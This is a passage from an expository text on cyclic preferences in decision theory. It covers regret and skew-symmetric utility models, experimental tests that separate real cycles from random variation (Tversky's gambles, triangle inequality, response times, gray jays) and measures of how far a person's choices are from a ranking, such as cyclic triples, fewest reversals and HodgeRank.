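| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the person weighs a difference d as sign(d)|d|^1.05, so that a difference of 1 counts as 1 but a difference of 2 counts as about 2.07. X pays 1 less than Y in states 1 and 2 and 2 more in state 3. The sum is −1 − 1 + 2.07, or about 0.07, so she prefers X to Y. (Dividing by three for the probabilities would not change the sign.) By the same arithmetic, she prefers Y to Z and Z to X, each by about 0.07. All three gambles pay 2 on average, so if she weighed differences linearly, every sum would be zero and she would be indifferent among them.

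A very small increase in the less preferred option's payoffs would end any one of these preferences. If Y's payoff were 0.022 higher in every state, she would be indifferent between X and Y, and any larger increase would make her prefer Y. The increase needed depends on how far her weighing departs from linear.

| Power | Margin of each preference | Sure bonus that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
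| 1.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.24 |

At a power of 2 the bonus is 12 per cent of the average payoff, which is no longer obviously small. Powers below 1 reverse the cycle, because small differences then count for relatively more. As the power approaches zero, each state counts equally regardless of the size of the difference. Y then beats X because it does better in two of the three states, and the gambles become another case of Condorcet's paradox, with states in place of voters.

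Peter Fishburn developed a closely related theory called skew-symmetric utility. It replaces the weighed difference with a function φ(x, y) of two outcomes, which need not depend on their difference but must satisfy φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). This means that x's advantage over y is the same size as y's disadvantage against x. If φ(x, y) equals u(x) − u(y), the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility and there are no cycles. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, extended Fishburn's work and derived a form of regret theory from axioms, which shows that a theory of choice can be systematic without transitivity. For choices between two acts, the axioms resemble those from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility, except that Sugden drops transitivity and strengthens some of the others.

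In its best-known form, Fishburn's theory evaluates separate gambles by comparing every outcome of one with every outcome of the other. With Blyth's three spinners, if φ is 1 whenever the first score is higher and −1 whenever it is lower, the agent prefers whichever spinner is more likely to win, and those preferences form a cycle. If φ is instead the difference between the scores, the agent ranks the spinners by their averages, which are 3.2 for B, 3 for A and 2.8 for C. The theory gives no cycle for X, Y and Z when they are treated as separate gambles, because each then yields 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability.

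This is a problem for regret theory. X, Y and Z offer the same chances of the same payoffs, so someone who cares only about what she gets has no reason to prefer X to Y. If she also cares about regret, she has a reason, but then regret is part of the outcome. Like the gambler with Blyth's spinners, she may be facing different options in each comparison, so her preferences may not form a cycle.

### Agreement up to ε

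Each of these models can describe a person whose preferences mostly follow a single scale u. Her preferences agree with u up to ε if she prefers the higher of any two options that differ by more than ε on that scale. Otherwise, she may prefer either or neither. The scale is not a full utility function, because she may prefer the lower of two close options. It must also measure more than order, since a gap of ε would have no meaning if we could renumber the options in any way that preserved their order.

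The coffee drinker agrees with sweetness up to one and a half lumps, and her preference for less sugar matters only when two cups differ by less than that. For the person with regrets, let u be the average payoff over all gambles that pay between 1 and 3. The payoffs of two such gambles differ by at most 2 in any state, and raising a number between 0 and 2 to the power 1.05 changes it by at most 0.07. The weighed average therefore differs from the plain average by at most 0.07. If one gamble's average is higher than another's by more than that, she prefers it, so she agrees with average payoff up to 0.07.

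Agreement up to ε also limits where cycles can occur. If a person prefers one option to another, the second can be at most ε higher on the scale, because otherwise the person would prefer it. In a cycle of three, moving from each option to the one it beats leads from the lowest to the highest in at most two steps, so all three lie within 2ε of one another. By the same argument, the options in a cycle of n lie within (n − 1)ε of one another.

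The limit restricts short cycles more than long ones. If the coffee drinker had a row of cups with one to twenty lumps, she would prefer each cup to the next and the last to the first. Her preferences against sweetness would all be between neighbouring cups, but the cycle would span nineteen lumps. Tversky describes a car buyer who similarly moves between distant options through a series of close decisions. The buyer starts with the simplest model at $2,089, then adds power steering for $78, a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, feeling each time that the extra cost is negligible. With every accessory added, the car costs $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the plain model, because the extras together are not worth $504.

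Agreement up to ε is also more informative when most options are much further apart than ε, as they are for someone choosing among drinks that range from unsweetened to syrupy. If no two options on a scale differ by more than ε, even someone who tosses a coin for every comparison agrees with that scale up to ε. Three options in a cycle always lie within 2ε of one another, so the scale is little help in predicting choices among just those three.

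ε need not be small in these models. A person in Tversky's model can have weighing functions as steeply curved as we like, and Fred's view of money is an extreme case. We need evidence about the person to determine the shape of the functions or the size of the threshold.

Tversky doubted that such behaviour is necessarily irrational. Comparing options one attribute at a time saves effort, and he thought the resulting choices might match a person's true preferences very well in ordinary circumstances. People who do this assume, in his words, "that the world is not designed to take advantage" of them. His experiments deliberately broke that assumption, as does a car salesman who offers a long list of cheap accessories.

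## Experiments that separate real cycles from random variation

A cycle in someone's choices is weak evidence of a cycle in their preferences. People often answer the same question differently when asked again, and answers that vary will sometimes form a cycle by chance. Someone who tosses a coin for each of the three pairs among A, B and C will produce a cycle one time in four, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. Even someone who ranks A above B and B above C, but slips on one choice in ten, will produce a cycle about 9 per cent of the time.

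Experimenters therefore offer a person the same pair of options many times and record P(x, y), the proportion of times the person chooses x over y. They then have to work out which proportions a person without cyclic preferences could produce.

### Conditions on choice frequencies

The usual conditions are versions of *stochastic transitivity*. Suppose a person chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time.

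- **Weak** stochastic transitivity requires her to choose x over z at least half the time.
- **Moderate** stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z) to be at least as high as the lower of P(x, y) and P(y, z).
- **Strong** stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z) to be at least as high as the higher of the two.

If a person takes tea over coffee 70 per cent of the time and coffee over juice 80 per cent of the time, they must take tea over juice at least 50 per cent of the time to meet the weak condition, 70 per cent to meet the moderate one and 80 per cent to meet the strong one. Anyone who breaks the weak condition also breaks the other two. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani report in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) that most experimenters have looked for violations of the weak condition.

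But a person can violate even the weak condition while having a consistent ranking at every moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (*Transitivity of Preferences*, 2011) imagine a student who repeatedly asks his adviser to choose between two meeting places. She always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day.

| Day | Closest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre | library | coffee shop |
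| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni centre | library |

She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each on two days out of three. This is Condorcet's paradox with days in place of voters. If the student asked about each pair once, on a day picked at random each time, her answers would form a cycle one time in three, more often than if she had tossed a coin for each answer.

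Regenwetter and colleagues recommend a different condition, the *triangle inequality*, which nobody who always follows some ranking can break:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

Suppose a person ranks x above y on 90 per cent of days, and y above z on 90 per cent of days. Each ranking fails on 10 per cent of days, so both hold on at least 80 per cent. On those days she also ranks x above z, so she must choose x over z at least 80 per cent of the time. If she does so only 70 per cent of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, and no mixture of rankings can account for her choices, even though they satisfy the weak condition. The adviser's sum is ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓, which is exactly 1.

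The converse also holds when people must pick one option from every pair and there are at most five options. If the frequencies satisfy every triangle inequality, some mixture of rankings could have produced them.

### Mistakes and changes of mind

The adviser never makes a mistake, but her ranking changes. Another person might have a single utility function but sometimes choose the worse option. In the simplest model, an independent random error raises or lowers the difference between u(x) and u(y) each time she compares them. If the errors are equally likely to favour either option, she will choose the better one at least half the time and so satisfy the weak condition.

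Someone with a consistent ranking may still break the triangle inequality if she sometimes chooses by mistake. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of someone who always ranks x above y and y above z. She makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time when comparing x with y or y with z, and 25 per cent of the time when comparing x with z. Adding her probabilities of choosing x over y and y over z, then subtracting that of choosing x over z, gives 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is above the inequality's limit of 1.

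| Source of variation | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| one ranking, with mistakes less than half the time on every pair | always holds | can fail |
| a changing mixture of rankings, with no mistakes | can fail | always holds |

So a violation of either condition shows that a person has cyclic preferences only if the experimenter can rule out one kind of variation. People probably vary in both ways. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober argued in 2014 that people are transitive in different ways. If so, a single account of the variation may not fit everyone.

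### Tversky's gambles

Tversky's main experiment used five gambles, each with a single prize. Regenwetter and colleagues later repeated it with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

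Participants saw the chances of winning as probability wheels. Neighbouring wheels look much the same, so a person might choose between them by the size of the prize and prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The wheels for a and e are clearly different, so the same person might prefer e to a for its better chance of winning.

Eight students chose between each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between to keep them from repeating remembered answers. Tversky assumed that a student preferred whichever gamble in a pair they chose more often. Some of these majority choices formed cycles, and he concluded that individuals can have cyclic preferences.

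He had selected the eight from 18 volunteers after a preliminary session suggested they were prone to cycles. Selecting people this way can show whether such people exist, but not how common they are. The statistical evidence was also weaker than it looked. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data and found only one statistically significant violation of the weak condition. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis. A later Bayesian analysis by In Jae Myung and colleagues supported Tversky, though it did not consider mixtures of rankings.

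Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the same data against the triangle inequality. Six of the eight students had choice frequencies that violated it, but five of those violations were small enough to be due to chance. Only one student's violation was too large for that, which is one volunteer in 18 if the ten Tversky excluded would have shown no violation. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 article in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*, reports that several later attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern of cycles failed.

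The students also had to choose one gamble from every pair, even if they were indifferent or could not decide. A person in that position may choose each option about half the time. Small samples of such choices often produce majority cycles by chance, so forced choices can make a lack of preference look like a cyclic preference.

### Cycles that run mainly one way

A researcher can ask many people each question once, instead of asking each person the same question many times, and compare how often cycles run in each of the two possible directions. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden did this in 1991. Regret theory predicts cycles in one direction, and they tested whether those cycles were significantly more common than the reverse, on the reasoning that random mistakes should produce both equally often.

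Mistakes can also produce cycles that mostly run in one direction, though. Suppose everyone ranks A above B and B above C, and makes a mistake on one choice in ten. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A takes only one mistake, on the last pair, and has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1 per cent. The reverse cycle takes two mistakes and has a probability of only 0.9 per cent. Nine in ten cycles would therefore run in the same direction, although nobody had cyclic preferences. The chance that all 17 of May's cyclic students would cycle the same way would then be about one in six. But mistakes at that rate would have produced only five or six cycles among his 62 students, so they do not explain his result.

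In 1993 Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiments of Loomes and his colleagues and found that transitive preferences with random errors could account for the choices. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this explanation required some error rates above 25 per cent. They consider such models unsatisfying when the error rate approaches the 50 per cent of a coin toss. Economists later designed a test specifically to detect such cycles, but they observed only a few and could not rule out random error. The direction of the cycles therefore gives regret theory some support but does not establish that any particular person had cyclic preferences.

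### Testing for a mixture of rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 data sets of choices pooled from many people, including May's and those of Loomes and his colleagues. The choice frequencies broke the conditions for a mixture of rankings in 12 data sets, and significantly so in four. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results in 107. Pooled data have limited value here, however. If they fit a mixture of rankings, that may be because people's rankings differ, and a few people with cyclic preferences could easily go undetected.

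Their own experiment tested individuals. They recruited 18 undergraduates without screening them for cycles. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five gambles:

- the updated version of Tversky's gambles
- cash gambles that all had an average payoff of $8.80, which made the trade-offs harder
- gambles for gift certificates, such as one for about 40 coffees or one for about 15 sandwiches

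Each student made 818 choices, including practice rounds and other gambles added to reduce the effects of memory. At the end, each played one of their chosen gambles for real.

Regenwetter and colleagues analysed 54 sets of choices, three for each student. Only two sets significantly violated the conditions for a mixture of rankings, and chance alone would produce two or three violations at the 5 per cent threshold. They concluded that the students' choices, like most earlier data, were consistent with transitive preferences that change over time.

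However, both significant results came from the same student, one in each set of cash gambles. Each would occur by luck less than 1 per cent of the time. If the results were independent, the chance that any of the 18 students would produce two such results would also be below 1 per cent, so this student's results are harder to attribute to luck than the total suggests.

To check that their test could detect cycles, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 choosers whose true frequencies no mixture of rankings could produce. The test correctly rejected a mixture for 76.6 per cent of them. But these choosers were drawn evenly from all the frequencies that a mixture rules out, so many would have been far from any that a mixture allows. Someone who usually follows a ranking and only rarely has cyclic preferences might satisfy every triangle inequality. The experiment is therefore good evidence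 against frequent, strong cycles, but much weaker evidence against slight ones.

### Looking at whole patterns of answers

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak but objects to testing for them with frequencies alone. He imagines a person who chooses between each pair of A, B and C in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34 she makes the opposite choices. Every round is a cycle, yet her sum is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, so she satisfies the triangle inequality. Her frequencies are almost the same as those of the adviser, who has a perfect ranking every day.

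To tell real cycles from random variation, an experimenter has to look at which answers a person gives together. Regenwetter and colleagues did not do this, because they assumed that each answer was independent of the others, as if the student had drawn a new ranking for every question. Birnbaum tested this assumption on their data. He compared every round of a student's answers with every other round, and for 15 of the 18 students, rounds closer together in time tended to be more alike. If the answers had been independent, a result this lopsided would have had a probability of only 0.004.

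Birnbaum suggests that people's preferences may change gradually during an experiment. In his illustration, a single number determines how a person weighs chances of winning, and it slowly falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The person begins by ranking Tversky's gambles from the most likely win to the largest prize and ends with the opposite ranking. Their preferences are never cyclic along the way, but they also don't draw a new ranking for each question.

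He prefers a *true-and-error model*, in which a person has one set of preferences during each round, possibly cyclic, and makes random mistakes in reporting them. The experimenter asks each question twice in the same round. If the answers differ, at least one must be a mistake. If the error rate is e, the answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a person who gives different answers 18 per cent of the time has an error rate of 10 per cent. Once researchers have estimated the error rates, they can estimate how many of the observed cycles probably come from mistakes.

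Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez had used this method in 2007 with 327 people, who chose twice between each pair of modified Tversky gambles with prizes 100 times as large. For a set of three gambles, they estimated that about 1 per cent of people had truly cyclic preferences. Of the 183 participants who changed their choice on at most one of the ten pairs, 141 gave the same transitive ranking and 17 gave the reverse ranking.

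This method can also reveal cycles that Regenwetter and colleagues' test misses. One of their 18 students chose a over b 90 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent and c over d 80 per cent, taking the larger prize in each case. But the student also chose d, which had the better chance of winning, over a 80 per cent of the time. All four choices appeared together in 12 of the 20 rounds. If answers were independent, a mixture of rankings would produce this cycle in at most 31.6 per cent of rounds, and the chance of seeing it 12 or more times would be 0.008. Birnbaum is cautious about the result because he could have found such a cycle in any of five sets of four gambles. His own criticism of independence also makes that probability less reliable. Even so, this is the kind of cycle Tversky predicted, and the student had not been screened.

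Birnbaum suspects that Tversky's cycles may have been real, but he rejects Tversky's explanation that people consider one attribute at a time. People who did so should ignore any attribute on which the options are equal. Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered a choice between a gamble that paid $4.25 or $3.25 and one that paid $7.25 or $1.25, with the same chance of the higher prize in both. When that chance was 5 per cent, 95 per cent of people chose the first gamble. When it was 95 per cent, only 7 per cent did. Most people were therefore combining prizes with chances instead of comparing them separately. Birnbaum suggests that cycles could arise from an illusion in which two slightly different probability wheels look identical.

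### Using response times

Choice frequencies cannot separate errors from preferences without some assumption about the errors. In 2018 David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reported evidence of cyclic preferences using both the weak condition and the triangle inequality. Birnbaum replied that mixed rankings and mistakes could explain the choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to settle such disputes by also measuring how long people take to choose.

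Their method relies on two well-established findings in psychology: people make more mistakes when two options are close, and they also take longer to choose. Mistakes should therefore tend to be slow. Suppose a researcher sets a deadline and counts only the choices between x and y that a person makes before it. If x is at least level at every possible deadline and ahead at some of them, the person prefers x to y. In symbols, the condition is

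P(x, y) F(x, y)(t) ≥ P(y, x) F(y, x)(t) for every time t,

where F(x, y)(t) is the share of choices of x that took no longer than t. If the person passes this test for every preference around a cycle, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count the cycle as real.

The adviser example shows why a mixture of rankings can fail the test. Suppose the three places are evenly spaced in each day's ranking. On the two days when she chooses the alumni centre over the library, they are next to each other in her ranking, so she decides slowly. On the day she chooses the library, it comes first and the alumni centre last, so she decides quickly. Her fastest choices therefore favour the library, even though she chooses the alumni centre more often overall. The method reveals no preference for the alumni centre over the library, so it does not confirm the apparent cycle.

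Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments. In one, Clintin Davis-Stober and colleagues had 60 people each make 960 choices across 20 pairs of gambles. In the other, Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues had 30 people choose between five gambles while in a brain scanner, with each of the ten pairs shown 20 times. The results below are averages across participants. A "loop" is any series of options that returns to its start, so it may contain a cycle.

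| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loops that break weak stochastic transitivity | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| Loops in which response times reveal every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of those loops that are cycles | 19.2% | 13.8% |

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and random noise can explain these cycles. Multiplying the last two rows suggests that the method confirms cycles in about 4 per cent of all loops in the larger experiment and 7 or 8 per cent in the smaller one. The researchers regard the number of confirmed cycles as a minimum, because some unresolved loops may also contain real cycles.

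This minimum may be too high. The method allows for almost any kind of error in a person's choices, but it applies the condition to the frequencies and times observed in a small sample. One participant in the scanner chose a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425 in 13 of 20 trials, and the $425 gamble over a 35 per cent chance of $450 in 18 of 20. But they chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 12 of 20. The method counts these preferences as a real cycle. A fair coin comes up heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time, so the last preference could easily be due to chance. Different loops also share comparisons, so one misjudged preference can create several false cycles.

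The method also assumes that how quickly a person decides depends on how strongly they favour one option at that moment. If someone's preferences changed during the session and they also got faster with practice, the quicker answers that came with their later preferences could make them seem to have a cycle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found no significant difference in the proportion of confirmed cycles between the first and second halves of the sessions, which makes this explanation less likely.

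### Gray jays

Some of the clearest evidence comes from birds. In 2001 the biologist Thomas Waite offered gray jays, which store food, a choice between raisins at different distances inside a tube:

- A: one raisin, 28 cm into the tube
- B: two raisins, 42 cm in
- C: three raisins, 56 cm in

Every bird preferred A to B and B to C, but none preferred A to C. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data, four of the 12 birds significantly violated the triangle inequality. At a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce four or more such results among 12 birds about once in 450 experiments. Bateson (2002) reports that honeybees have also violated weak and strong stochastic transitivity when choosing between food sources that differed in two respects.

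Some biologists suspect that changes in an animal's condition cause cycles like these. A hungry jay may rank the tubes differently from a full one. But if its hunger varied in the same way during all three comparisons, its choices would still be a mixture of rankings, so they would satisfy the triangle inequality. Hunger could explain the result only if the jays were hungrier during some comparisons than others, or if they also made random mistakes.

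### Where cycles appear, and how often

The jays twice passed up an extra raisin when getting it meant going another 14 cm into the tube. But they no longer preferred the nearer option when going 28 cm farther gained them two extra raisins. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found the same structure in their most frequent cycles, where people accept a series of small trade-offs and then reverse them all when they compare the first and last options directly. An additive difference model can produce such cycles.

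The direction of the cycle varies. Tversky expected people to choose larger prizes when comparing neighbouring gambles and better chances of winning when comparing distant ones. The participant in the scanner did the opposite, choosing the better chance between neighbouring gambles and the larger prize between distant ones. If that cycle was real, it cannot have arisen because the participant failed to notice small differences in probability. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's experiment and found that a simplified additive difference model fitted most individuals very well. Many of these individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in ways the model predicted. This suggests that the violations are more orderly than pure error, though it does not rule out changing rankings. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues,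 in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), compare models in which an advantage on one attribute can make up for a disadvantage on another with models in which it cannot.

Estimates of how often people cycle depend heavily on what researchers count. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about one person in a hundred had a real cycle among three particular gambles. One of Regenwetter and colleagues' 18 students violated their conditions significantly, and Birnbaum found signs of a cycle in another student. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the response-time method to two experiments and confirmed at least one cycle for most people in each. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a person who faces dozens of possible cycles has many more chances to show one than a person who compares three gambles, and because the response-time method is more likely to count chance results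 as cycles.

Most people's choices among similar gambles are therefore close to a ranking, or to a few rankings that change over time. A small minority probably have stable cycles that chance does not explain, and many others may have an occasional one. Nearly all of these experiments used options designed to make cycles likely, so cycles are probably rarer when the options differ more clearly.

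## Counting cycles and measuring distance from a ranking

Several measures of how far a person's choices are from a ranking require only the person's answers about pairs of options and, in some cases, how much each answer is worth to them. These measures can give very different results for the same person.

Suppose an agent compares four options, A, B, C and D. The table lists the most she would pay to have the first option in each pair instead of the second.

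| Preference | She would pay |
|---|---|
| A over B | $3 |
| B over C | $2 |
| C over A | $1 |
| A over D | $20 |
| B over D | $20 |
| C over D | $20 |

Her preferences among A, B and C form a cycle, and she likes D much less than any of them.

### Cyclic triples

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting *cyclic triples*, sets of three options among which preferences form a cycle. The four options here contain four triples (ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD), of which only ABC is cyclic.

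Counting cyclic triples also detects longer cycles if the person has compared every pair and has no ties. Suppose someone prefers W to X, X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to W. If they prefer Y to W, then W, X and Y form a cyclic triple, and if they prefer W to Y, then W, Y and Z form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle until only three options are left.

A quick way to count cyclic triples is to subtract the number of triples with a winner from the total. A triple without a cycle has exactly one winner, the option that beats both of the others. An option that beats w others therefore wins w(w − 1)/2 triples. A, B and C each beat two options, so each wins one triple, and D wins none. Three of the four triples have a winner, so the fourth is cyclic.

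Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count into a coefficient by comparing it with the largest number of cyclic triples possible:

coefficient = 1 − (cyclic triples ÷ maximum).

For n options, the maximum number of cyclic triples is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) gives the maximum for four options as 2. The agent has one cyclic triple, so its coefficient is 1 − ½ = 0.5, halfway between a ranking with no cycles and preferences with the maximum number.

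Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would do just as well as the agent on average. Each of the four triples would have a one-in-four chance of being cyclic, so the average number of cyclic triples would be one. Of the 64 ways to answer the six questions, 24 produce no cyclic triple, 16 produce one and 24 produce two, so random answers would match or beat the agent's 62.5 per cent of the time.

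The count is more informative when there are more options. The film-goer who misplaced one answer among ten films has one cyclic triple out of 120. The maximum is 40 and coin tosses would produce 30 on average, so her coefficient is 0.975, against 0.25 for the average coin-tosser. With 50 options, the coin-tosser's average falls to about 0.06. A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore further above chance with 50 options than with ten, and researchers should report the chance level beside it. R Documentation's *circular* describes a statistical function that reports this level. It also warns that the function's usual approximate test may be wrong for fewer than eight options.

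The coefficient does not allow for ties. An experimenter can tell people to toss a mental coin when they are indifferent, but this can turn a tie into a cycle. For example, Mr. S.'s colleague, who is indifferent between the full and the assistant professorship, would appear to have a cycle half the time. Kułakowski instead counts every triple that violates transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B and C to D, and is indifferent between all the other pairs, then has four inconsistent triples out of four but no cycle. The extended index therefore measures departures from transitivity, and a high value need not mean that there is a cycle an exploiter could use.

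### Fewest reversals

The psychologist Patrick Slater saw no good reason to count cycles of three options, and remarked that Kendall and Babington Smith had defended this choice only as simple and convenient. In *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons* (1961), he instead counted the fewest answers that a person would have to reverse to be left with a ranking. The agent would have to reverse only one of her six answers, since reversing any one of her three preferences among A, B and C breaks the cycle.

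Two people can be equally consistent by one count but not by the other. The film-goer prefers her fifth film to her third, and reversing that answer restores her ranking. Suppose a friend has the same ranking but prefers the tenth film to the first. He also needs one reversal, but he has eight cyclic triples to her one, because each of the eight films in between forms a cycle with the first and the tenth. His coefficient is 0.8, compared with her 0.975.

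The difference matters when they choose from a menu. The film-goer has no best option on only 32 of the 1,023 possible menus of ten films. Her friend has no best option on 255, because any menu with his first film, his tenth and at least one other leaves him without one. Slater's measure counts the answers that are out of place, while the triple count also reflects how far out of place they are.

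Finding the number of reversals does not always identify a single nearest ranking. Nurmi (2014), in *Are we done with preference rankings?*, shows that a cycle of three options has three nearest rankings. For the agent, they are:

- A, B, C, D, if she gives up C over A
- B, C, A, D, if she gives up A over B
- C, A, B, D, if she gives up B over C

Each nearest ranking puts a different option first. Nurmi also reproduces an example with seven options and two nearest rankings, in which the option at the top of one ranking is at the bottom of the other. Reaching either ranking requires reversing four of the 21 pairwise preferences. We can therefore know how far someone's preferences are from the nearest ranking even when several rankings are equally near.

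We can break the tie by measuring each reversal by the amount the agent would have paid for the preference she gives up. The smallest change that restores a ranking is then to reverse her preference for C over A, at $1. This gives the ranking A, B, C, D.

Repeated choices can also provide weights when nobody has asked about money. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, developed such a method while studying treatments for cancer of the larynx. They treat a preference as more intense the more consistently a person repeats it. Their procedure starts with the choices a person made every time, then adds the others in order of consistency. If the preferences already in place imply an answer by transitivity, that answer overrides a less consistent choice. If the choices that never varied form a cycle, Maas and colleagues treat it as probably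 genuine and recommend going back to the data rather than forcing a ranking.

Finding the fewest reversals becomes difficult as the list grows. Four options have 24 possible rankings, but twenty have more than two billion billion. Computer scientists call this the *minimum feedback arc set problem*. They draw an arrow from each preferred option to the one it beats, and look for the smallest set of arrows whose reversal removes every cycle. Alon proved in *Ranking tournaments* that the problem is NP-hard even when every pair has been compared. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of options.

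In practice the problem is easier than this suggests. Researchers can get as close as they like to the smallest number in a reasonable time, though more precision takes longer. Exact methods are also faster when few reversals are needed, as with anyone whose preferences are nearly transitive. *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) gives fast exact methods for a special class of cases. In these cases, the cost of the cheapest reversals equals the largest number of cycles that can be packed together without using any arrow more often than its weight allows. For example, the agent's one cycle uses the arrow from C to A, which has a weight of only 1, so the cycle fits once, and the cheapest reversal costs $1.

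### Splitting payments into a utility and a cycle

Reversing a preference is all-or-nothing. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, instead find the utility function that best fits the amounts by which options are preferred to one another, and then measure what it leaves unexplained. They developed this method, known as HodgeRank, to rank things such as films and websites from many people's ratings, but the same calculation works for one person. Psychologists had already used least squares on paired comparisons, and Kaiser and Serlin, in *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons*, had developed a measure of how well the resulting scores fit together, which they tried out on university football teams.

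The aim is to score each option so that the difference between two scores matches what the agent would pay to have one option instead of the other. No scores can match a cycle exactly, so the method chooses those that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

When every pair has an amount, the scores are easy to find. At the best fit, the errors in A's three comparisons must add up to zero, because otherwise raising or lowering A's score would improve the fit. Only differences matter, so we can also make the four scores add up to zero. A's score minus each of the other three then adds up to three times A's score minus the sum of the others, which is four times A's score. So A's score is a quarter of its total margin over the other options, and the same goes for B, C and D:

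- A: (3 − 1 + 20)/4 = 5.5
- B: (−3 + 2 + 20)/4 = 4.75
- C: (−2 + 1 + 20)/4 = 4.75
- D: (−20 − 20 − 20)/4 = −15

Subtracting the differences between these scores from the original amounts leaves the cyclic part.

| Preference | She would pay | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −0.75 | 1.75 |
| A over D | 20 | 20.5 | −0.5 |
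| B over D | 20 | 19.75 | 0.25 |
| C over D | 20 | 19.75 | 0.25 |
| Sum of squares | 1,214 | 1,201.5 | 12.5 |

In the last column, each option's gains and losses cancel. A, for example, gains 2.25 against B but loses 1.75 against C and 0.5 against D. The remainder therefore gives no option an overall advantage and consists only of loops. For the same reason, the two sums of squares add up exactly to the total. The cyclic share is 12.5 out of 1,214, or about 1 per cent, and the scores account for the rest. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

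The 1 per cent figure is based on squared amounts. *The Network HHD*, a paper that applies the same decomposition to sporting and other contests, compares the square roots instead, which puts the agent's cyclic part at about 3.5 out of 34.8, or 10 per cent. Both figures describe the same remainder, so anyone reporting a percentage needs to state which scale they used.

Scores can fit the amounts closely and still mispredict some choices. These scores account for 99 per cent of the squared amounts but predict only four of her six choices. They correctly predict A over B and the three comparisons with D, but they put B and C level and A above C, although she prefers C to A. The ranking A, B, C, D from the cheapest reversal predicts five. In the terms used earlier for agents who cycle between close options, she agrees with the scores up to $0.75, the gap between A and C.

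Jiang and colleagues interpret patterns like this as reliable on a coarse scale but not on a fine one. In their example, a group of gourmets cannot settle on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second group of foods to the first. Similarly, the agent's scores are a reliable guide to where D ranks but a poor guide to the order of A, B and C.

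The method also works when some comparisons are missing, though the calculation is then slightly longer. If some pairs haven't been compared, a cycle can exist without any cyclic triple. The self-torturer prefers each setting on his dial to the one below it and the first setting to the last. In that description, no three of the 1,001 settings have all been compared with one another, so the count of cyclic triples would be zero. Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part into loops that run around triples and longer loops that do not, and the self-torturer's cycle would be entirely of the longer kind.

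Errors in the amounts can also produce a cyclic part. With four options and six amounts, independent random errors of typically about $2 would add 12 on average to the cyclic sum of squares, which is close to the agent's 12.5. A researcher who had only estimated the agent's amounts would need to know how accurate the estimates were before concluding that the agent had a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026) have developed tests for this problem. They report that, for a fixed number of options, their tests detect cycles substantially better than the test based on Kendall and Babington Smith's count or its counterpart for amounts.

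### Payments that do not add up

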